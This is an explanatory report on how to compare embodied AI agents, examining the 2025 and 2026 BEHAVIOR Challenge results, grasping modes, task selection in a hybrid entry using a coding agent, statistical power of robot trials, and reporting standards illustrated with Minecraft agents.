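*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the numbers of houses and hidden layouts. Its authors' team came second in the 2026 challenge.

Teams could choose their controllers before they could choose their robot. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's 2025 rules already let them replace the default absolute joint angles with delta commands or hand positions, so entries could differ in their action interface in both years.

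The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* for 2025 ranks the standard and privileged tracks together. The winner, from the standard track, had a Q of 0.260 on the hidden layouts, while the best of the three privileged entries came fifth with 0.095. The winner had less information, so the unequal rules can't explain its lead. If the privileged entry had led, nobody could have told whether its lead came from a better agent or from the extra information.

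### Does the choice of robot include sticky fingers?

The BEHAVIOR Challenge's 2026 rules let teams customize the "grasping_mode" setting in their robot's configuration file. BEHAVIOR's *robot* page in the documentation for the OmniGibson simulator lists the possible modes as physical, assisted and sticky. Since the last two attach objects to the gripper, the 2026 rules as written permit abstracted grasping.

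The rules explicitly let teams change the robot file, which sets the grasping mode. They forbid teams from manipulating the environment directly, for instance by teleporting the robot or changing the state of objects, but that ban concerns the software that passes observations to the policy. The robot file also sets finger friction, so a team might stay in physical mode and give its robot's fingers unrealistically high friction.

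OmniGibson's code defaults to physical grasping, but any configuration file can override this. Neither He and colleagues nor Larchenko and colleagues state which mode they used. Larchenko's team, which won in 2025 and came ninth in 2026, treats a fully closed gripper as a missed grasp and usually reopens it, so grasping was not automatic. The team could still have used assisted mode, in which a robot also misses if the object isn't between its fingers.

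The grasping mode could affect scores a great deal. Larchenko and colleagues reviewed their policy's attempts at ten tasks and attributed about half of the failures to dexterity, most often inaccurate picking up or placing. These dexterity failures made up about 32% of all attempts. If the robot was gripping by friction, and attaching objects to the gripper would have prevented a third of the dexterity failures, success on those tasks would have been about 11 points higher. By comparison, the second- and fourth-placed entries of 2026 differ by only 9 points in full success. Every team has to submit its exact robot file, so the organizers could publish the grasping mode next to each score.

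### The same team a year apart

Larchenko and colleagues report that their learned policy's Q rose from 0.260 in 2025 to 0.371 in 2026 on the 50 shared tasks. Each figure comes from about 500 attempts, so the standard error of the difference is at most 0.03 and the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Several differences between the two tests could still have affected its size.

| Difference | Effect on the reported gain |
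|---|---|
| The time limit is a quarter shorter in 2026 | Probably makes it look smaller |
| 2026 entrants get no true segmentation | Probably little, since the policy works from ordinary camera images |
| Missing attempts from 2025 count as zero | Makes it look larger, if there were many |
| The simulator's code changed | The team saw no meaningful effect |
| Some layouts differ from the recordings | Could go either way |

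The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) accepted results from version 3.9.2 or the 3.9.3 series and reported consistent physics, images and policy performance between the two. The organizers' checks make 2026 entries comparable with each other, but they don't cover the code changes since the 2025 version.

Layout can matter a lot, as in the bacon-cooking task, where the policy's Q fell from 0.757 to 0. In seven of the ten public layouts of 2026, the bacon tray was on a lower fridge shelf, about 41 centimetres below its height in all the training recordings. The policy also failed in the other three layouts, so the lower shelf can't be the whole explanation.

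The gain is good evidence that the 2026 policy is better on these tasks, because the shorter time limit worked against it. It is weaker evidence for any particular cause, because the team trained the policy for longer, used recordings of twice as many tasks, and fixed a mistake in its data. The 2025 training had included the ends of recordings, where people kept moving after finishing the task, and this often taught the policy to stop too early.

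The team also changed the commands its network produces. In 2025 the network set the four torso joints separately. In 2026 it set two numbers, how far the torso bends down and how much it tilts, and software converted them into joint angles. People had used the same two controls to steer the robot for the recordings, so the network could no longer command a torso posture absent from those recordings. The robot fell less often after the change, so part of the improvement may come from a better action interface.

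Larchenko and colleagues have published their 2025 model, so anyone could run it in the 2026 simulator with the shorter time limit. That would remove most of the doubts listed in the table. The team estimates that testing a learned policy on all 100 tasks costs about $300.

The rise between the two years' winners is much larger, from 0.260 to 0.683, but the second figure covers 100 tasks. He and colleagues report that their own system averaged 0.588 on the old tasks and 0.639 on the new ones, using the public layouts. The new tasks were somewhat easier for it, perhaps because they are shorter. Judging by the published averages, people took about 306 seconds for a new task and 397 for an old one. On the 50 shared tasks, the second-placed system of 2026 leads the 2025 winner by 0.33. That gain is far too large for the change of tasks to explain, though a change of grasping mode could account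 for some of it.

### A coding agent on 14 chosen tasks

Larchenko and colleagues' hybrid entry used GPT-6 Astra to control the robot in 14 tasks and a learned policy in the other 86. On those 14 tasks, Astra had an average Q of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy alone. This comparison covers only those 14 tasks, so it doesn't show that Astra is about six times as good at household chores in general.

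The two agents worked in very different ways. The learned policy turns three camera images and the robot's body readings directly into motions. Astra writes short programs that use three tools:

- "observe" returns the camera views and a text description of the robot's state.
- "xyz" returns the position of every pixel relative to the robot, calculated from the depth image.
- "act" sends a goal, such as a position for the gripper, and a controller moves the robot towards it until it arrives, stalls or runs out of steps.

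The tools contain no ready-made grasp, and Astra gets no contact or force readings, so it has to judge from the images and finger positions whether it is holding something. But the simulated depth camera is almost perfect. The largest error in 3,598 measured positions was about a thousandth of a millimetre. When an earlier version of the tools estimated positions without depth, Astra missed objects by centimetres. Depth was a legitimate advantage, because the rules allow every entrant to use it. A real depth camera is much less accurate, which is why Batra and colleagues had asked designers to add noise.

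Astra also practised each task separately, in one long conversation connected to a simulator. It listed the difficult parts, saved the scene before one of them, tried it, and checked which goal conditions held. After repeated failures, it compared its movements with those in the human recordings, restored the scene and tried again. It wrote down the exact commands and measurements that worked. The team then froze the conversation and notes. Each test attempt began from a fresh copy, and Astra could no longer save or restore scenes or see the goal conditions.

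The practice used only training layouts, so the agent had not seen the test layouts. In the last two days of development, Astra succeeded in 8 of 17 first attempts on layouts new to it. The learned policy had been trained on 200 recordings of each task but had no comparable practice on individual tasks, since one network had to handle all 100.

Astra's attempts were slow and cost tens of dollars each. If Astra ran into repeated timeouts, a software error or a spending limit, the learned policy took over for the rest of the attempt. The score of 0.639 may therefore partly reflect the learned policy's actions.

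### How choosing the tasks affects the result

The team practised 27 tasks with Astra and assigned it 14. The learned policy was weak on all 14. On each, either Astra had done better in the team's own trials or the policy had scored about zero, so Astra could hardly do worse. This is a sensible way to build an entry, but it makes the scores on those tasks a poor comparison of the two agents.

Suppose two agents each always succeed at 50 of 100 tasks, and their strengths are unrelated. Both succeed at 25 tasks, both fail at 25, and each alone succeeds at another 25. A team builds a hybrid that uses the second agent for the 25 tasks at which only it succeeds, and the first agent for the rest. On those 25 tasks the second agent scores 100% and the first 0%, although they are equally good overall. The hybrid succeeds at 75 tasks, 25 more than either agent alone.

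In the actual entry, the learned policy had an average Q of 0.392 over all 100 tasks. That implies about 0.438 on the 86 tasks it still handled, four times its score on the 14 reassigned to Astra. Astra's results on those 14 tasks barely constrain its average over all 100, which would be 0.09 if it scored zero on the other 86 and 0.95 if it completed them all.

Random variation adds to the problem, because a task's score comes from only ten attempts. He and colleagues tested their system three times on the same layouts, and its Q for washing dog toys was 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A team that chose tasks from the first round alone would have classed this one as a weakness. If the team also used the first-round score in its comparison, the comparison would understate what the system can do.

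He and colleagues also calculated how much a team can raise its score by picking its best results after the fact. Their system had an average Q of 0.613 in three ordinary rounds. Taking the best result for each task from all their past tests raised it to 0.738, and taking the best result for each layout raised it to 0.891. Some of the first increase may be real, since different settings can suit different tasks, but no single version of the system achieved either score. The 2026 rules ban entries assembled this way, but they allow a team to assign tasks to different agents in advance, as Larchenko's team did.

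*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports a test of Astra on all 100 tasks, with one attempt at each within the official step limit. Astra completed 37. The learned system from He and colleagues completed 40.9% over three rounds. Astra's figure has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so the two scores are too close to rank. Astra also had different tools and preparation in this study than in the agent that Larchenko's team built, so the 37% doesn't measure that agent.

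Results on individual tasks also show that the low score of 0.108 reflects one policy, not learned policies in general. Larchenko's policy had a Q of 0.07 for cooking a brisket, a task that He and colleagues' system completed in 40% to 70% of attempts, depending on the round. Installing smoke detectors is better evidence for the agent, because Astra scored 1.0, while Larchenko's policy scored 0.10 and He and colleagues' system scored between 0 and 0.2.

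The scores do support a comparison between the hybrid and the learned policy alone. The hybrid's public score was 0.446, compared with 0.392 for the learned policy. The team had time to include only 106 of Astra's 140 attempts, and with all of them the hybrid would have scored about 0.466. The organizers didn't rerun this entry on hidden layouts, so the choice of tasks may be partly fitted to the public layouts.

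The team could have compared the agents themselves by testing both on 14 tasks drawn at random. This would have taken about the same amount of testing. Publishing Astra's results for all 27 practised tasks would also have helped, though the team had presumably chosen some of those because the policy was weak on them too.

### The final ranking of 2026

He et al. list the official results for the top six entries on hidden layouts. Larchenko's entry, in the last row, has only a public score.

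| Place | Team | Method, as listed | Q | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The North Star | Hierarchical system with recursive self-improvement | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2 | IF1001 (He and colleagues) | World action model | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 3 | Cyber | World action model | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| 4 | Anyverse | A²MEAS | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| 5 | Autolab | A²WLA | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| 6 | XYRobot | VLA with recursive self-improvement | 0.484 | 28.9% |
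| 9 | Larchenko and colleagues | VLA and GPT-6 Astra | 0.446 (public) | 27.3% (public) |

The winner's lead of 0.068 in Q over second place is far more than chance would produce, and the 0.019 between second and third is probably real, if the other systems vary about as much as He and colleagues' system did. Its Q varied between rounds with a standard deviation of 0.008, and the hidden test has twice as many attempts as one of those rounds. Fourth and fifth place are effectively tied.

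Public scores are less reliable for ranking. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* notes that they follow each team's own reported protocol. In 2025, The North Star's Q fell from 0.170 on public layouts to 0.120 on hidden ones. The two 2026 scores from He and colleagues were almost identical, at 0.613 and 0.615, even though the team had slightly simplified its system for the public score. With a gap of only 0.038 between sixth and ninth place, the sixth-placed system might therefore not beat Larchenko's on the same layouts.

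### What the second-placed team's account adds

A world action model predicts upcoming video frames together with the robot's movements. He et al. started from Nvidia's Cosmos 3 and trained it on the recordings of all 100 tasks. They report that performance improved substantially when they switched to this approach from VLAs based on π0.5. World action models took second and third place, which might seem to confirm that the approach is better.

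Measurements by He and colleagues suggest that most of their system's lead over Larchenko and colleagues' policy, which is based on π0.5, appeared after the basic model was finished. The trained model by itself had a Q of 0.434, only 0.042 above Larchenko's policy. Training extra weights for 17 groups of tasks raised Q to 0.494. Choosing the best version for each task and adding specialized weights for picking, placing, opening and closing brought it to 0.581, and the final system reached 0.613. The team warns that it didn't isolate every component and that the simulator was updated during the work.

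Choosing a version for each task on public layouts is another form of selection. The hidden test provides a check because its layouts played no part in the choice, and the score held up on them.

How often the system made new predictions also affected its score. With the same models, it scored 0.575 when it normally predicted again after 20 commands and 0.549 when it waited for 40. That difference of 0.026 is larger than the gap between second and third place.

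At least two teams, Larchenko and colleagues and He and colleagues, seem to have used the same robot. Larchenko and colleagues name the R1Pro, and the 23 commands used by He and colleagues match its default controls. People made all the recordings with the R1Pro, so the recordings would be much less useful to a team that used a different robot. The published ranking doesn't list each team's robot, controllers or grasping mode, so readers can't assume that all six leaders used the R1Pro.

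If two entries used different robots, the ranking would show which combination of robot and software met more goals in the simulator, but not which software was better. A one-armed robot, for example, may have to put down a mug before it can open a cupboard, however good its software is.

### Which comparisons hold?

| Comparison | Verdict | Reason or limit |
|---|---|---|
| The top six of 2026 as complete simulated systems | Holds, except for near ties | Same tasks, permitted sensors, time rule and hidden layouts |
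| The 2025 winner and the privileged entries | Holds | The winner had less information |
| Larchenko's learned policies of 2025 and 2026 | Holds with limits | Shared tasks only. Layouts and code differ, and the cause of the gain is uncertain |
| The winners of 2025 and 2026 by overall Q | Fails as a measure of the size of progress | Different sets of tasks and possibly different robots or grasping |
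| Larchenko's hybrid and the learned policy alone | Holds with limits | Public layouts only, and some of Astra's attempts are missing |
| Astra and the learned policy in general | Fails | The team chose the 14 tasks for the policy's weakness and, in part, for Astra's strength |
| World action models and VLAs as methods | Fails | The systems also differ in routing, timing and extra training |
| The leaders as robots that someone could build | Undecided | Depends on whether any of them used assisted or sticky grasping |

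## What should a report of results state?

Batra and colleagues asked designers for a "clear and reproducible description" of an agent's commands and sensors, and a statement of how far its training and built-in knowledge overlap with the test. They did not say what the description should contain. It should at least let another laboratory rebuild the problem the agent faced. The table below covers the five axes and the other conditions that can change scores or rankings. Its example entries describe an invented arm agent in the mug task.

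| What to state | Example entry | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Action interface, and who carries out each command | Agent positions the gripper and closes the fingers. Supplied software solves the joint angles. Nothing attaches automatically | An interface that grasps for the agent hides its grasping failures |
| Control signal and rate | Chunk-wise delta hand positions, 20 per second, 10 between predictions | Errors can add up, and the robot moves without a new image for longer or shorter periods |
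| Sensors, with their positions, resolution and noise | Wrist and room cameras, 224 × 224 pixels, depth error of 1 cm | An agent may depend on one viewpoint or on perfect depth |
| Privileged information, in training and in the test | Exact mug position for training rewards, none in the test | Help in training can produce a better policy, but help in the test changes the task |
| Environment settings | 20 kitchens, mug moved by up to 30 cm, 5 to 10 other objects, mugs can break | Clutter, distance and breakage affect some agents more than others |
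| Instruction and success rule | "Put the mug in the cupboard." Mug inside and door closed when the attempt ends | Agents may react to the wording, and a looser rule accepts more attempts |
| Time and retry rules | 180 simulated seconds, simulator pauses while the agent computes, any number of grasps | Extra tries can make up for clumsy grasping |
| Training data and prior exposure | 200 demonstrations in 10 other kitchens with the same mug | An agent can repeat memorized movements in a familiar scene |
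| Supplied tools | Segmentation model and grasp planner from the organizers | The tools may do much of the work |
| Software versions | Simulator 3.2, scoring program 1.4 | An update can change the physics or the scoring |
| Attempts, and how the researchers chose them | 3 trained policies, 100 attempts each from a fixed list of starting positions, all counted | Few attempts leave wide uncertainty, and picking the best results afterwards inflates a score |

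Readers can compare two agents by putting their tables side by side. Any line that differs might explain a difference in score, and if a line is left blank, readers can't rule out that factor as an explanation.

### How much the missing details matter

Researchers often discover what a paper left out when they try to reproduce its scores. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *vla-eval*, did this for six VLAs while building shared evaluation software. On LIBERO, they came within one point of the published score for five of the six. To get that close, they had to compare intermediate values with the original code, because one wrong setting could ruin a result:

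- X-VLA's success on LIBERO fell from 97.8% to 42% when it received the robot's body readings from the wrong source.
- OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO's long tasks fell from 95% to 56% when the software used a different convention for rotations.
- Mixing up absolute and delta commands gave a score of 0%. Both kinds consist of seven numbers, so the data alone don't reveal the mistake.

Another model, GR00T N1.6, scored 0% without an input that existed only in an internal version of the SimplerEnv simulator. After Choi and colleagues rebuilt the missing parts, it scored 59.7%, still 8 points below the published figure. Their software now saves its own version number, the benchmark's settings and the outcome of every attempt with each result. Developers still have to describe the training data themselves.

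Published settings also change scores. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, kept each VLA fixed and changed one test condition at a time. The public configuration of π0.5 carries out 50 commands before using a new image, which takes 2.5 seconds on LIBERO. Cutting that to 10 commands raised its success on the Object suite from 85.7% to 98.2%. X-VLA normally carries out 30, and cutting that to 5 lowered its success on the long tasks from 91.0% to 58.2%. A benchmark that set the same number of commands for every model would therefore favour some models.

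The choice of starting positions can hide even larger differences. With 10 commands between images, π0.5 scored 98.2% on the Object suite and X-VLA scored 97.8%. When the researchers then moved the target object by 4 to 12 centimetres, π0.5 succeeded in 89.5% of attempts and X-VLA in 22.1%. They counted only positions from which a third VLA succeeded at least 75% of the time, which is good evidence that the moved tasks were still possible.

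A report should state the exact instructions given to the agents, because their wording can reverse a ranking. LIBERO-Plus adds simulator settings such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381" to the instructions in 85% of its variants. Removing these settings raised the success rate of SmolVLA-LP, a version of SmolVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus, from 7.3% to 59.0% on the Object tasks. On the same tasks, π0 went from leading SmolVLA-LP by 36.5 percentage points to trailing it by 12.4. Eight of the ten models tested changed by at most 8.2 points, so a developer testing only those eight might have missed the problem.

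A new version of the scoring program can have the same effect. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) compares two versions of the program behind a robot-safety leaderboard. For one pair of VLAs, which model looked safer depended on the version. The interval for the difference in safety cost was −16.0 to −12.4 with the current version and 1.8 to 3.1 with the released one.

Audits suggest that researchers describe their comparisons better than their uncertainty. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) examined 185 claims that something learned in one setting had helped a robot in another. In 145 of them (78%), the comparison isolated the supposed cause of the improvement. Only 15 (8%) also reported the number of attempts or training runs together with the spread of the results. Some of the other researchers may have repeated their experiments without publishing the spread.

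### What published guidance asks for

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, ask researchers to report four things about every experiment:

- what exactly counts as success, for the whole task and for each step
- how many attempts the robot made under each condition, as well as the percentage
- when the attempts took place, and whether the evaluator alternated between policies or tested them in separate sessions
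- what the starting conditions were, and how they relate to those in training

Three researchers in one laboratory once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over on the table. Two called it a failure and the third called it a success. Their group therefore recommends writing the success rule before the test and having someone who didn't write it do the scoring.

A report should give the dates of its trials, because a change in the room can affect results without anyone noticing. One shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting arrangements. After the staff reorganized the laboratory, it failed in all 8 attempts from the same arrangements. If the policy still worked 65% of the time, the chance of eight failures in a row would be about 1 in 4,400, so something in the room had probably affected it.

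Under the guidance, a report should also describe failures, which helps readers judge how a score might depend on the interface. In one test, a robot had to put an energy bar on a tray. Policy A succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and policy B in 14. In six of its seven failures, A didn't grasp the bar or dropped it. B picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it put the bar in the wrong place or moved away from the tray. With abstracted grasping, A might have succeeded in up to 19 attempts, while B would probably have stayed at about 14.

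Toyota Research Institute, where Kress-Gazit and her co-authors also worked, applied much of this advice on a large scale. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) tests whether training on many tasks improves robot policies. The team ran 50 real or 200 simulated attempts for each combination of task, policy and condition. Evaluators of the real robots did not know which policy they were running. A separate group checked the scoring of about 27% of the real attempts and disagreed with the original judgment of success in 2.3% of those.

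The study shows why a report should state the time limit. Policies that turned a mug the right way up did better on the real robot than in the simulator, although simulation is usually easier. Attempts in the simulator ended at a fixed time, while the evaluator decided when to stop the real robot. When the Toyota team counted only the real successes that came within the simulator's time limit, the real success rate was about as low as in the simulator.

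Ide and colleagues propose a card with six items: starting states, the instruction the model received, the number of commands between observations and their rate, the action interface and time limit, how the researchers paired attempts and handled randomness, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint or settings. Stating that rule makes it harder to choose favourable results after the fact.

Neither list would be enough to compare agents with different interfaces. The four items from Kress-Gazit and colleagues omit the action interface and supplied tools, which matters little when one laboratory compares policies on the same robot. The six-item card includes the interface but omits training data and tools, so a reader could not tell a VLA that planned its own grasps from an agent that called a grasp planner. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) covers more of the table. It recommends reporting the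 action interface, timing, data subsets, model and code versions, test conditions, failures and statistical methods.

### How many attempts are enough?

If an agent's attempts are independent, the 95% interval around its success rate p after N attempts is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ N)

Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of experiments. At a success rate of 50%, they have these widths.

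| Attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% ± 31 points |
| 20 | 50% ± 22 points |
| 50 | 50% ± 14 points |
| 100 | 50% ± 10 points |
| 200 | 50% ± 7 points |
| 1,000 | 50% ± 3 points |

The formula is only a rough approximation when there are few attempts. The Wilson interval is more accurate. For five successes in ten attempts, it runs from 24% to 76%, which is still too wide to tell a poor robot from a fairly good one.

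In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) reviewed 13 papers on real robots and found that they typically used 10 to 20 attempts per condition and that none reported confidence intervals. If a robot succeeds in 70% of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 40% to 89%. With the same success rate in 20 attempts, the range is 48% to 86%. The Toyota team warned that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power".

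Larger tests take a long time. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that measuring a success rate to within ±10 percentage points takes about 100 real attempts. Comparing two policies on ten tasks would then take 2,000 attempts, or about 167 hours at five minutes each. A laboratory that can't run that many can still publish its counts of successes and attempts, so that readers can calculate the interval themselves. For example, Kress-Gazit and her co-authors reported that two of their policies flipped and served a pancake in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 attempts. From these counts, they estimated an 11% chance that the policy with the lower success rate was actually better. Ten times as many attempts with the same success rates would have settled which policy was better.

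Attempts at the same task also tend to succeed or fail together, so 500 attempts can contain much less information than the formula assumes. If each task has m attempts whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the effective number is about

N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.1, 50 attempts at each of ten tasks are equivalent to 500 ÷ 5.9, or about 85, independent attempts. This correction matters when estimating how the agent would do on other tasks like these ten. Similarly, a thousand attempts with one unfamiliar mug are weak evidence about unfamiliar mugs in general. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of changes to a robot's hardware setup, accounts for the correlation by recalculating its scores thousands of times from random selections of whole tasks, but warns that ten tasks may be too few for the resulting intervals to be reliable.

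None of these intervals accounts for differences between training runs, as the Toyota team acknowledges about its own. *RoboSeed* (2026), an audit of robot models, found that none of the models it audited had complete results from at least three separate training runs.

Reports also need to state how attempts that broke down were treated. Huang and colleagues, in their arena of planning and manipulation tasks, counted attempts that ended in software errors as failures, including two that the model's provider had caused. Leaving such attempts out would make an unreliable service look better than it is.

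### Starting from the same positions

Some starting positions are much easier than others. When Kress-Gazit and her co-authors compared two shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements, both policies always succeeded from three of them and mostly failed from a fourth. Overall, one policy succeeded in 72% of attempts and the other in 80%. If one had started mostly from the easy arrangements and the other from the hard ones, the gap in their success rates could have been large without either policy being better.

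Researchers can prevent this by testing every agent from the same starting positions. On real robots, Toyota's evaluators arranged the objects to match an image laid over the live camera view. They ran all the policies in random order, resetting the scene to that arrangement each time, before moving on to the next arrangement. The random order kept changes in lighting from consistently favouring one policy.

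Pairing makes a comparison fairer and more precise. For example, two agents might each attempt the mug task once from the same 100 starting positions.

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| A fails | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A leads by 60% to 50%. If the researchers ignore the pairs, the 95% interval for this lead is 10 ± 14 points, so B could easily be better. If they use the pairs, the interval is 10 ± 7 points. Both agents succeed or both fail from 86 of the starting positions, so these results don't help show which agent is better. A wins 12 of the other 14. Two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven only 1.3% of the time. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which *NS-VLA* (2026) used to compare two VLAs on 1,200 paired variants of LIBERO tasks.

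How much pairing helps depends on how often the agents' results differ. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of Δ, the number of pairs needed is about

(1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − Δ²))² ÷ Δ²

where d is the share of starting positions from which only one agent succeeds. For a 5-point lead, this gives about 310 pairs if d is 10% and about 780 if d is 25%. Without pairing, each agent would need about 1,570 attempts at success rates near 50%. Arkhangelskiy gives the same formula but reports 600 to 1,500 paired attempts, which matches the formula only if each pair counts as two attempts.

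Measuring how long each success takes can reveal differences between policies with fewer attempts than counting successes. *PhAIL* tested four policies that moved objects between bins. Comparing all the completion times could usually distinguish GR00T from ACT, a smaller policy, with 25 attempts per object, whereas comparing success rates within a fixed time could not, even with 30. A difference in completion times doesn't show which policy is better. ACT ranked first or third depending on how the times were summarized.

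Testing agents from the same starting positions can still favour one that trained on nearly the same scenes. In LIBERO's Object suite, for example, the target always starts within 5 millimetres of its position in the training demonstrations. A report that uses shared starting positions therefore still needs to state each agent's prior exposure to the test scenes or similar ones.

### Three ways to get a Minecraft diamond

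Minecraft is a video game in which players dig up materials and turn them into tools. Diamonds are a popular goal for AI agents because getting one takes many steps. A player must make a wooden pickaxe, then a stone one, then an iron one, because only an iron pickaxe or better can mine a diamond.

Three well-known agents have reached this stage. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an agent that learned from online videos of people playing and then improved by reinforcement learning. Voyager (2023) uses the language model GPT-4 to write programs and saves the working ones in a library. DreamerV3 (2023) learns by reinforcement learning without human demonstrations. Some lines of the reporting table show how much their problems differed.

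| | VPT | Voyager | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | Diamond tools | Diamond tools | A diamond |
| Action interface | Mouse and keyboard, 20 actions per second | Programs that call ready-made game functions | Simplified actions, in a game where blocks break faster |
| What it receives | The screen image | Text about the game's state | Images, plus readings such as the inventory |
| Prior exposure | Videos of human play | GPT-4's training, including text about Minecraft | No human demonstrations |

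Making a diamond pickaxe is a harder goal than collecting one diamond, because the agent needs three diamonds and then has to craft the tool. VPT crafts by dragging items to the right slots with the mouse, while DreamerV3 can craft an item with one command. A skilled human player needs more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to make diamond tools. A single line in a Voyager program can replace hundreds of those actions.

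Faster block breaking mainly helps an agent that learns by trial and error. Normally, a player has to keep hitting a block to break it, and stopping resets the progress. If an untrained agent had a 95% chance of continuing to hit at each step, it would keep going for 20 steps 36% of the time, but for 100 steps only 0.6% of the time. When blocks take long to break, it would rarely get the rewards it needs to learn from.

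These differences rule out ranking VPT and DreamerV3 as learning methods, because each had an advantage that the other lacked. VPT had harder controls than DreamerV3 but could learn from human players, which DreamerV3 could not. If one agent had won despite having every disadvantage, the result would have been convincing, as when the 2025 BEHAVIOR winner beat entries with privileged information.

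Voyager's result can't show that it sees or moves better than the other two, because it gets facts about the game as text and uses ready-made functions to move. The result is better evidence that a language model can plan a long series of steps and reuse its own programs. Voyager could be compared with VPT as a complete system if both played the same version of the game with the same time limit and the organizers allowed Voyager to access the game's state.

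Comparisons within VPT's own interface are more reliable. Its developers can compare the agent before and after reinforcement learning because the controls stayed the same. They can also compare its speed with that of humans using a mouse and keyboard, provided they report how often the agent succeeds and the resolution of its images. To compare DreamerV3 with VPT, researchers would have to retrain DreamerV3 with normal block breaking and the full mouse and keyboard controls.
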